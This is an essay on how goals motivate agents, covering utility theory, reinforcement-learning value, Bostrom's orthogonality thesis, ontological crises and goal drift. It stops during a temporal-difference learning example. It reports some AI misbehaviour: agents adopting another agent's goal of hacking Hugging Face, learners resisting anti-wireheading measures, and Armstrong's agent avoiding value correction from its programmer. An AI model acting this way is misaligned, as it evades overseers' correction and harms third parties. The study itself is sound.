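# Can an agent be moved by any objective it is given? Abstract goals, reward and motivation

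## The question and the terms it uses

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on their expected consequences, such as a person, a rat in a maze or a chess program. Theorists of agency usually assume that the agent has a goal and study how it should pursue it. They write less about what it takes for a goal to move the agent in the first place. This omission matters most for abstract goals, such as justice or the maximisation of some number, because an agent can't consume them or physically feel them. Philosophers treat this as a problem about reasons and desires, while neuroscientists and machine learning researchers treat it as a problem about reward.

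In *Valence & Normativity*, an essay from his series on how brains evaluate thoughts, Steven Byrnes imagines someone telling a man that it is important to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops. When the man asks why, the speaker answers that otherwise the number would be odd, which would be bad. When the man asks why that would be bad, the speaker has no further reason to give. The man understands the objective and could sort a wardrobe by it if somebody paid him to, but he has no desire to follow it. Byrnes contrasts this with a speaker who says that following a certain principle will bring justice to the oppressed. The listener considers that claim because justice for the oppressed already appeals to him.

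Byrnes thinks the appeal of an abstract goal, traced back far enough, comes from innate drives such as hunger, pain and the wish for other people's approval. This report uses "grounding" for the claim that an abstract goal motivates only because its learned value derives from basic rewards of this kind. A common reply is that an agent can have any goal. Whether that reply bears on grounding depends on what "can have" means. It could mean that the man could adopt the belt-loop rule just by deciding to, even if it doesn't appeal to him, or that an engineer could build a machine that pursues it.

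### Three senses in which a goal can be arbitrary

In one sense, an objective is a description of behaviour. Whatever an agent does, an observer can write down some function that its behaviour maximises. This is a mathematical fact, so it is as true of a man who ignores belt loops as of one who obsesses over them.

A designer can also give an agent an objective by building it into the process by which the agent chooses. This is an installed objective. For example, the designer of a chess program writes the procedure that ranks positions, and could have written one that ranks them by some silly criterion instead. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. This thesis concerns installed objectives because it is about what kinds of agent could exist.

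In the belt-loop conversation, which involves neither, somebody gives a new goal in words to an agent that already exists and already has whatever motivates it. A declared objective is a goal put into words in this way, whether by another party or by the agent itself.

These claims are easy to confuse, and inferring one from another is always a mistake. Describing an agent as having an objective changes nothing in the agent. Installing an objective changes the agent's machinery, while declaring one only adds a sentence to what the agent hears or says. For example, turning the dial on a household thermostat gives it a new target temperature, but telling it the new temperature does nothing.

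Declaring a goal sometimes leads a person to pursue it, but often it doesn't, and Byrnes explains why. When someone says "I'm gonna quit smoking", they are mostly thinking about saying so, and the appeal of that thought depends heavily on how the listener will react. Going without cigarettes is a vague future prospect that adds little to the appeal. The speaker can therefore be sincere and still smoke that evening. But a declared objective can strongly influence what some agents do. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) cites a case from July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The goal came from another AI agent rather than a human. The case does not establish what in the agents' training made them ready to adopt it.

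### Utility

Writers on AI often use terms for goals loosely. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley lists value functions, loss functions, reward functions and preference orderings as equivalents of utility functions. The differences between them don't affect his argument, which concerns a problem they all face when several objectives can't easily be reduced to one scale. The differences matter here because some of these things only describe choices, while others help cause them.

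A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Bentham and Mill took the numbers to measure pleasure or happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, most decision theorists now take them to measure only preference, so A has more utility than B for someone if she prefers A to B. Her preferences need not be selfish. A parent who would rather die than lose a child has a utility function that gives the child's death a lower number than the parent's own.

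The classic justification for using such numbers is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It deals with lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, set out the four conditions that it places on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
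- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B in the agent's eyes. No outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third thing, C, into both.

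An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ),

where the lottery L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, outcome O₂ with probability p₂, and so on.

Steele and Stefánsson show how to find utilities using three holiday destinations. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then offer her either a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, adjusting the odds until she is indifferent. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is ¾·1 + ¼·0 = ¾. The zero point and scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would have been 4, and the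 new function would have described the same preferences. In general, any function a·*u* + b with positive a describes the same preferences as *u*.

The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities do carry information. In the companion entry's example, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry with a cumbersome umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, against 0.6·0 + 0.4·10 = 4 for leaving it at home. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

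A utility function therefore gives a good deal of information about how an agent trades one outcome against another, but none about how strongly any of them moves the agent. Steele and Stefánsson point out that the same function fits two people who share the whole holiday ranking, down to the same 3/4, even if Cardiff is a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* makes the related point that if an agent's preferences satisfy the constraints of such a theorem, theorists can represent the agent as having numerical desires, though it need not have any such numbers in its head. Levine likewise writes that the agent behaves "as if" it were maximising.

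Some economists identify preference with choice, so that preferring even-looped trousers just means being disposed to pick them, and the preference cannot explain why anybody picks them. Steele and Stefánsson report that most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, which is closer to a motive. But the theorem takes that judgment as given and does not explain where it came from. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) describe decision theory as assuming agents with fixed options and settled values, an assumption they set out to relax. The man with the trousers does not fit that assumption, because he has no settled view about belt loops.

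### Why every agent maximises something

If utility functions may range over anything at all, the claim that an agent maximises one becomes empty. The clearest proof is a construction by Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*. Dewey was interested in agents that apply a utility function to their whole history of actions and observations. Take any agent, and let A be the rule that fixes its next action given everything that it has done and observed so far. Then define

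U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one that A dictates at that point, and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns 1 by acting as it does and would have earned 0 by acting in any other way. So it maximises U, whatever kind of agent it is and however it behaves. Dewey himself concluded that he could not show that utility maximisers of this kind behave in any characteristic way, because every agent is one of them.

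The man in the shop buys trousers without looking at the loops, and U assigns 1 to histories in which he does so. If the speaker had somehow converted him, he would count loops, and a different U would assign 1 to histories in which he does that. In both cases the function is defined to match his behaviour after the fact, so it cannot be what caused that behaviour.

The objection that this trivialises a serious theorem is partly right. Once a theorist fixes in advance what counts as an outcome, the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions rule out some patterns of preference, and real people break them. In a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, which Steele and Stefánsson present with a hundred numbered tickets, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Yet many of the same people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400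 on 34, with nothing on the rest. The second choice is the first with the $2,400 prize removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, so by independence the preference should not flip. No utility function over sums of money fits both choices. A function that distinguishes "nothing" from "nothing, after turning down a sure $2,400" may fit them, and Dewey's function always will. Calling someone a utility maximiser therefore means less the more freely the outcomes can be redescribed.

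Even a well-behaved description doesn't settle what an agent's goal is, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic. Its map probably labels the motorway as the customer's address, but its goal could also be to put pizzas on motorways. The map is part of the drone's world model, the part of an agent that represents how things are and predicts what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Many pairings of a world model with a goal fit the same behaviour, and without further assumptions we can't identify the true pairing, however long we watch.

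A utility function can cause an agent's behavior as well as describe it. This happens when a program computes the function and picks the action that scores highest. The function is then an installed objective. The mathematics looks the same in both cases, which is probably why people so readily infer a motive from a description.

### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, using a numerical score called the reward. This signal changes what the agent does or values. In a program, it comes from a reward function that the programmers write or train. In animals, according to Byrnes, innate drives play the role of the reward function. He describes them as circuits that the genome specifies, located largely in the hypothalamus and brainstem. They mark pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and he thinks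 there are probably hundreds more, many of them social. Rewards that need no learning, whether they come from a drive or a programmed function, are called primary rewards.

Reward is different from a goal, and Byrnes insists on this distinction for innate drives. A drive is a mechanism that emits a signal in certain situations, whereas a goal such as getting out of debt consists of concepts that a person had to learn.

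A woman saving for a house can serve to keep the terms apart. Say that each of the next three years of saving costs her something, through cancelled holidays and a cold flat, and score each year's reward as −1. In the fourth year she moves in, to warmth and comfort and the admiration of her friends, which come to +10. Leave out everything after that. The discounted return is the sum of these rewards with later ones counting for less:

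G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is this year's reward, r₁ is next year's, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, her return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58.

Nobody knows the return in advance. Value is the return that an agent can expect from where it now stands, given how it will act. It obeys a simple recursion:

value now = reward now + γ × (expected value of the next situation).

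Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives this recursion for an agent that always takes its best available action, but uses utility in place of reward, which shows how easily the terms are interchanged. Working backwards from the fourth year, which is worth 10, we get −1 + 0.9·10 = 8 for the third, 6.2 for the second and 4.58 for the first. So the value of her situation rises every year, even though her reward stays at −1 until the fourth. Value can also fall while her reward stays the same. Suppose she learns in the first year that the bank has an even chance of refusing her the mortgage, and that a refusal would leave her with a reward of 0 in year four. That year is now worth 5 in expectation, and her present situation only about 0.94.

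Her brain has to estimate value from experience rather than calculate it from known figures, and so does a program in most interesting environments. Such an estimate is called a learned value, and the part of the system that produces it is called the critic. For example, a bank statement provides no warmth or food and would do nothing for a newborn, but the woman is pleased when it shows a higher balance because money has accompanied good things throughout her life. Psychologists call something like the balance a learned reward, as opposed to a primary reward. The critic can also be wrong, and she might still be pleased by the balance while inflation is making the house unaffordable.

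None of this appears in her utility function. An observer who offered her suitable gambles might find that her utility is 1 for owning the house, 0.6 for renting with her savings intact and 0 for renting without savings. From these numbers, the observer can predict that she will risk her savings only if her chance of getting the house is above 60%. The numbers would be the same if she wanted the house for its garden or to annoy her brother.

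Byrnes uses "valence" for the signal that marks a thought as one to pursue or drop. If the thought of transferring money to the savings account has positive valence, it stays in mind and she will probably make the transfer; if it has negative valence, another thought replaces it. In his model, a thought's valence is usually the critic's estimate, which the brain adjusts by a rule similar to a standard one in reinforcement learning. An innate drive can override the estimate at any moment, as when she touches a hot pan.

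The psychiatrist George Ainslie doubts that the list of basic rewards is innate. He notes that people have built their lives around many different things, including collections, theories and delusions, and infers that the sources of intrinsic reward are probably not confined to inborn patterns "but open to arbitrary choice". He thinks that much reward is available at will. If he is right, the man in the shop might be able to make a private game of belt loops and enjoy it, without having any drive specific to belt loops. But Ainslie still holds that reward does the motivating, so even on his view, declaring an objective would not be enough to move an agent unless the agent also found reward in it.

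### Two senses of "grounded in reward"

The claim that the woman's wish for a house is grounded in reward may be about the wish's history, namely that past rewards, through learning, made the idea of the house attractive to her. Or it may be about the wish's content, namely that she really wants reward and the house is a way to get it.

The two claims lead to different predictions. Suppose someone offers her a device that would trigger every rewarding signal in her brain that the house would have triggered, while she goes on living in the cold flat. If reward is what she wishes for, she should accept. This would be wireheading, which means acting on the reward signal instead of on what it was meant to measure. If reward is only part of how she came to want the house, she may well refuse, because she plans using her world model, and the future it predicts with the device does not include the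 house.

Both kinds of agent seem possible among machines. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an advanced reinforcement learner that tries to predict its reward and works against each measure meant to stop it wireheading. It contrasts this learner with Dewey's observation-utility agents, which judge outcomes by an estimated utility function and do not have that particular problem. Training an agent on reward also does not reliably make it seek reward. Levine notes that agents trained to maximise a reward function often do not adopt that function as their own goal once deployed, especially when the new environment differs from the training one.

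Byrnes's claim is about where wants come from. He compares wanting justice for the oppressed with wanting to sit down after standing too long, and holds that the two wants consist of the same mental stuff, in that each gets its force from innate drives, mainly social ones in the first case and energy-saving ones in the second. This is compatible with people who fight for justice wanting justice itself and scorning a pleasant illusion of it, and it does not imply that they are secretly after pleasure. On this account, the man in the shop has no past that would have made an even number of belt loops attractive to him, but he could still acquire one. If the people whose good opinion he cared about began to prize even-looped trousers, and warmed to him whenever he wore a pair, he might after some months count loops in the shop without thinking of those people at all.

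## Whether any goal can be built into an intelligent agent

An engineer could apparently write a preference for even-looped trousers straight into a machine's program, instead of instilling it through months of other people's approval. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that such a machine is possible, however intelligent it is. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines a final goal as one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. His examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay and another whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

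Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers him irrational, but Bostrom takes no position on that, since the man could still be an excellent planner. A later essay, *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, uses the same example to argue that the thesis needs more defence than it usually gets, while granting that it may be true. Müller and Cannon (2021) ask in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* whether people who warn of AI catastrophe keep to this narrow sense of intelligence when they predict that machines will surpass humans overall.

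Bostrom attaches some conditions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. For an agent to have a goal at all, the goal may need to be part of how it makes decisions, and the belt-loop rule is not part of how the man in the shop makes his. Bostrom also notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible but hard to build.

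### A planner with a replaceable evaluator

A common way to defend the thesis is to divide an agent into two parts. A planner works out what would happen if the agent did one thing or another, and an evaluator scores the predicted results. The argument then needs three premises:

1. The same planner works with any evaluator.
2. Designers can write any goal as an evaluator over the things that the planner represents.
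3. The evaluator stays the same while the agent learns and grows more capable.

To see how the parts fit together, imagine a machine in a workshop with a supply of wire. It runs through a loop:

- Observe: images and other readings come in from its sensors.
- Update: it revises its world model to fit them.
- Generate: it lists some plans that it could carry out.
- Predict: it uses the world model to work out what each plan would probably lead to.
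- Score: the evaluator gives each predicted outcome a number, and the machine works out the expected score of each plan.
- Act: it takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected score, then observes again.

Suppose an agent has two plans. In plan A, it runs a press that has a 90% chance of making 100 paperclips and a 10% chance of jamming and making nothing. In plan B, it runs an older machine that reliably makes 40 paperclips and 200 staples. An evaluator that counts paperclips gives A a score of 0.9·100 = 90 and B a score of 40, so the agent chooses A. If an engineer swaps in an evaluator that counts staples, the scores become 0 and 200, and the agent chooses B, even though its observations, world model, plans and predictions haven't changed.

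This loop doesn't require a history of reward. A program for noughts and crosses can play through every continuation of the game in advance, because the board can be filled in at most 9·8·7·…·1 = 362,880 orders. If its programmer scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, it will play perfectly in its first game. If she reverses the signs, the same search will select the best moves for losing.

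Chess and Go have too many continuations to search them all to the end, so a program must stop partway and estimate how good a position is. The engineers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, wrote the estimate by hand, using the number of pieces on each side and various positional considerations. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a neural network that had learned to estimate a position's value from the results of games, so it had a learned value in the sense defined earlier. But the rules of Go already defined a win, and AlphaGo needed learning to find out which positions lead to one. These programs are counterexamples to the claim that no system can pursue a goal without a history of reward. They don't refute Steven Byrnes's claim about innate drives, which concerned brains.

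Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, defends a version of the first premise with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars in wealth for every paperclip that humans make. People could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. They would remember to eat, and they would do research that leads to more paperclips later. The entry infers that a machine could plan equally well without the payment, because planning only requires answering factual questions about how many paperclips each policy would produce. In the entry's stronger version of the thesis, such an agent need not be more twisted or inefficient than any other, and any difficulty comes from the goal itself. For example, nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, whatever the payment.

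The offer moves the people in the story because they already want wealth. In the machine, the scoring step has the same role that the money has for them. So the story supports the claim that a planner can serve any tractable goal, but it does not explain how a particular agent comes to have a goal.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues against separating the planner from the evaluator. In the real world, the number of things an agent could do or consider grows explosively, and an agent without values cannot tell which of them are relevant. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the frame problem. Animals avoid it because evolution gave them built-in ways to select what is relevant. For example, an animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out before being poisoned, without surveying the alternatives. Heylighen concludes that no physical computer could calculate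 a realistic utility function, and that an intelligence cut off from values would be overwhelmed by possibilities.

Heylighen is right that generating plans takes a great deal of work, which the workshop example avoided by giving the machine two plans. But chess also has far more possible games than any computer could examine, and Deep Blue's engineers coped by writing rules of thumb about what was worth examining. Those rules served the goal of winning, and a machine that makes paperclips would need rules suited to paperclips. His objection therefore shows that the planner is less neutral than the first premise suggests, since changing the evaluator may mean changing much of the search as well. It doesn't show that only a special class of goals can guide a search. The objection is stronger against an evaluator meant to capture everything that people value, because he thinks no complete list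 of criteria exists for that.

### Writing the goal down

A chess program can determine from the board and the rules whether it has won. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that this is a special case, and that nobody could write in advance a function that measures success at complicated goals in the outside world. He tries to write one for an agent that maximises the number of paperclips in its future light cone, the part of the universe it could ever affect. The function must return a number of paperclips, and Millidge considers two candidates for its input.

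The function could take the agent's observations as its input. The designers would then have to know what a light cone full of paperclips looks like through the agent's sensors. The agent also loses credit for any paperclip it can't see. If it has twelve paperclips in view and turns to fetch more wire, its score drops to zero until it turns back. Millidge expects such an agent to spend its time staring at paperclips. It may still fetch wire if the extra paperclips will make up for the score it loses meanwhile, but once paperclips fill its field of view, making more adds nothing. The function also stops working properly when the agent replaces a camera or adds a new kind of sensor.

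The other possible input is the agent's internal state, its running estimate of how the world is. This estimate can include paperclips in a closed drawer, so the agent no longer needs to watch them. But the designers have to find what represents paperclips inside a machine that is still learning and may come to represent the world in ways they don't understand. If the agent later reorganises its world model, the function may rely on a part of it that no longer represents paperclips.

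Peter de Blanc had already named this second difficulty an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of states and things it uses to model the world, and the crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal isn't well defined. His example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects. Its new world model may not include atoms at all, so the agent would still have a utility function but nothing to apply it to.

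De Blanc proposed translating the agent's utility function U from its old ontology, O₀, to its new one, O₁. He looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to a probability distribution over several. The utility of a new state is then the probability-weighted average of U over the old states to which φ sends it. To find φ, he also sets up a map from O₀ to O₁ and adjusts both maps until each model, when translated, predicts the other's state transitions and observations as closely as possible. The method uses only the structure of the two models, not the names of their states.

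He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program mapped the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and the new second and fourth places to the old second and third. It mapped the new middle place to the old second and third places with a probability of about one half each. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

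The answer would be less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places. That place is one step from the right-hand end and two steps from the left-hand end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits the fourth place and the second fits the third. De Blanc's map gives the fourth place a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5. That's a reasonable compromise, but the original function didn't determine which description mattered, because it only assigned a number to a place.

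De Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and movements, and takes too much computation for large ontologies. Some goals may have no counterpart to translate into. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) mention an agent that wants to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven and then works out that there is no heaven.

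Millidge concludes that a capable agent will need a learned utility function, which its designers train on examples of situations paired with scores, though he admits he can't prove this. If he is right, designers can't simply install a finished goal, and an agent's experience will partly determine what it pursues. This doesn't amount to grounding, because the agent could learn the function without ever receiving reward for its own actions. People could label situations as good or bad, and the agent could learn from those labels as an image classifier learns to recognise cats. The learned function moves the agent because its designers have put it in the scoring step, and it wouldn't move anything if it were used to sort photographs instead.

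A defender of the thesis can also reply that a badly written evaluator is still an evaluator. The agent that stares at paperclips has a definite goal and might pursue it with great skill, for example by fighting off anyone who tried to block its view. An agent with a broken utility function may therefore coherently pursue something that nobody intended. Millidge expects a different failure from learned functions. A planner searches for whatever scores highest, so it tends to find situations unlike any in the training examples that the function scores highly by mistake. He thinks the result would be incoherent action fitted to random errors rather than the steady pursuit of an alien goal. Both failures seem possible. A function that counts visible paperclips is simple and behaves predictably in new situations, whereas a neural network far from its training data often doesn't. In either case,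 the second premise holds only for goals that designers can express in terms that the agent's world model has and will keep.

### Keeping the goal fixed

Even a well-written evaluator might not last, because an advanced agent may be able to alter its own program. The usual argument that it would keep its goal is that it has to judge any change by the goal it has now. Miller and his co-authors give the example of a paperclip maximiser that considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it still wants paperclips, it would choose whichever goal leads to more of them, which is normally the one it already has. Arbital makes the same point about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and doesn't want them.

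Bostrom accepts this argument as a general rule but lists exceptions. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Storing a rarely used part of a utility function may take more resources than it is worth. Other parties may care what goals the agent has, or may use what they know about those goals to decide how to treat it.

Miller and colleagues describe how a machine that values paperclips could gain by changing its own utility function. Suppose Alice can do the machine a favour that would gain it ten paperclips, in return for a reward that would leave it with three fewer. The machine promises the reward, but once Alice has done the favour, it will have more paperclips if it breaks its promise. Alice knows this, so she refuses and the machine gets nothing. Now suppose the machine rewrites its utility function so that breaking its word is worse than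 losing three paperclips, and Alice can inspect the new function. She does the favour, the machine gives her the reward, and it ends up with seven paperclips, which is a better result even by its original standard.

Alice is responding to the function the machine actually has, so the machine can't keep its old function and behave as if it had the new one. Under the old function, it would have no motive to pay when the time came. According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually want to change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its old function better, it cares how others will treat it, and they can at least partly observe the function. In one odd case they describe, a machine that expects enemies could visibly make itself hate green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and the world would have more paperclips, which is what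 the machine originally wanted.

How far the goal drifts depends on how powerful the machine is compared with others around it. Miller and colleagues expect a machine far more powerful than everything around it to keep its goal, because it doesn't need anyone's trust. A machine with a few powerful rivals would probably change its goal somewhat, and its intelligence would affect which changes it made. In their most extreme case, many equally advanced machines compete for scarce resources, and any machine slightly less competitive than its neighbours does not survive. If a machine gains resources by devoting more of its utility function to influencing others, the survivors will devote nearly all of theirs to that, unless they agree on a limit.

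A series of changes can also leave an agent with a goal that its original goal would have ruled out. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks, detests paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. Under their shared function, the extra thumbtacks they can make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although it consented to both changes.

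Miller and colleagues present all this as a challenge to what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in any environment. They do not challenge the weaker claim that each combination of goal and intelligence is possible in some environment. Their argument is game-theoretic and involves no experiments on real systems, but it undermines the third premise as a general rule. It also describes the closest case in this literature to adopting a goal by decision, since the machine acquires a new final goal because it chose to, though its motive for the choice comes from the goal it already had.

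In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) studies agents designed to change their values. He assumes that such an agent learns its values from people, for instance by asking them what is right. Millidge thinks designers will have to build this kind of agent. It must start with some values, because otherwise it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. But whatever those values are, they give it a reason to influence what it learns next. A clever agent could get the answers it prefers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired or asking a leading question.

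Armstrong's main example, Cake or Death, is named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer first, and it will fully adopt whatever answer it gets. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5·3 = 1.5. If it asks, it expects to hear "cake" half of the time and bake one, which its current values, still divided between the two goals, rate at 0.5·1 = 0.5. The other half of the time it expects to hear "death" and cause three, which the same values rate at 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

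The agent's mistake is to use its present values to judge what it will do after its values have changed. If it judged each future action by the values it would then have, the cake would be worth 1 and the deaths 3. Asking would be worth 2, so it would ask. But Armstrong shows that the problem can recur if the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is then worth 1 for certain, while not asking leaves the agent undecided and is still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask.

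To prevent this, Armstrong requires that no action should change the agent's expected future confidence in any set of values. An answer can still move the agent's confidence in cake from one half to 0 or 1, but before it asks, the confidence it expects to have afterwards must, on average, equal its present confidence. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must therefore value cake already. The requirement must also hold given any further fact, or an agent might avoid learning that the right option is whichever one turns out to be harder. Armstrong says it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

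He offers a cruder alternative that compensates the agent for the change. When it moves from utility function *u* to utility function *v*, its new score becomes

*v* − E(*v* if it changes) + E(*u* if it does not change),

where E stands for the expected amount. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 by the standard of *u* if nothing changes, and 40 by the standard of *v* if it switches. After the switch it expects 40 − 40 + 100 = 100, the same as before, so it has no reason to resist the change or to seek it. Until then it acts purely on *u*, and this has a cost. The agent will sacrifice any amount of what it is about to value for a tiny gain in what it values now. It might also see no point in maintaining the part of itself that performs the updates.

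### Possible agents and likely ones

Recent defenders of the thesis often defend a modest version of it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes it to mean that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, supplements Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. It continues a story about alien birds that evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. One bird explains that an alien with other aims wouldn't be disagreeing with them about whether thirteen is correct. The birds' rule is as odd as the one about belt loops, and they follow it because evolution built it into them.

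The more forceful criticism of 2026 concerns which goals advanced systems will have. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published in April, concedes that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that its goal would not survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. An agent devoted to paperclips has to keep translating a human-scale concept of a paperclip into each new ontology it adopts, and the essay argues that it would probably lose to rivals that value intelligence and power for their own sake. The essay cites human history as weak evidence, since an urge to explore the next valley somehow turned into mapping the cosmic microwave background.

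The obvious objection is that a paperclip maximiser could gain most of the same advantages by seeking power as a means to its goal. The author replies that competition also tests whether a system of motives holds up as the agent reflects and its ontology changes. The author says the real crux is whether an agent with a stupid goal might grow powerful quickly enough to eliminate all its rivals, leaving little competition to select against it. The author's answer is that keeping such power would take constant intelligence. A reader commented that ants thrive by being well tuned to their surroundings, which is a fair reason not to assume that selection always favours intelligence. The essay contains no measurements, but the author names evidence that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets through large changes of ontology.

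In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor describes intelligence and values as neither independent nor identical. Her view fits the difficulties with the second and third premises, since what an agent can want depends partly on how it represents the world, and this representation changes as it learns.

These criticisms don't rule out every installed goal, since programmers do install goals without reward learning when the agent's world has fixed rules and a program can compute whether the agent has reached the goal. For goals about the outside world, they may have to train the evaluator, and it may drift. Even if all three premises were true, they would establish only that for each goal, some possible agent pursues it. Arbital states that the thesis doesn't cover every architecture. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical design, can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as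 a reward signal. The human brain is also only one architecture, and it may allow people to acquire new aims only through the kind of learning Byrnes describes.

The thesis therefore does not support the idea that telling an agent its objective is enough to motivate it. If a visitor tells the paperclip machine to maximise staples, the machine receives the instruction as sound at its observing step. It may add to its world model that the visitor wants staples, and it may predict very accurately what would please him, but it will still score its plans by the number of paperclips. A machine that could edit its own evaluator might add staples to it, but only if its current evaluator gave that edit a high enough score, perhaps because the visitor had offered wire in exchange. If its designers had installed an evaluator that gives high scores to doing whatever people ask, the visitor's request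 would be enough to start it making staples, because it would already have the goal of obeying him.

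## How an abstract idea gains motivating force from reward

Nobody writes a scoring step for a child who will grow up to care about justice, as a designer did for the paperclip machine. According to Steven Byrnes, her brain has to learn the value of such an idea, starting from the things her innate drives reward. The standard model of how value spreads from one thing to another is temporal-difference (TD) learning, a family of algorithms that improve each prediction by comparing it with the next one.

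### The temporal-difference rule

Suppose an agent moves from one situation to the next and receives a reward r on the way. It compares what it expected with what it now has reason to expect:

error = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

V(now) and V(next) are its learned values for the two situations, and γ is the discount from the house-saving example. The agent then corrects its first estimate by a fraction of the error:

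new V(now) = V(now) + α·error

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. The error is positive if the agent gets more reward than it expected or the next situation looks more promising than it expected. A situation can therefore gain value without bringing a reward itself, as long as it leads to another situation that already has value.

Suppose an animal always walks through three places, A, B and C, and finds food worth 1 just after C. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.5, all three values start at 0, and the animal updates each place's value as it leaves. On the first trial, the values of A and B don't change, because each leads to a place worth 0. The error at C is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises C's value to 0.5. On the second trial, the error at B is 0.9·0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises B's value to 0.225, while C's rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the error at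 A is 0.9·0.225 − 0 = 0.2025, which raises A's value to about 0.10.

| After trial | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

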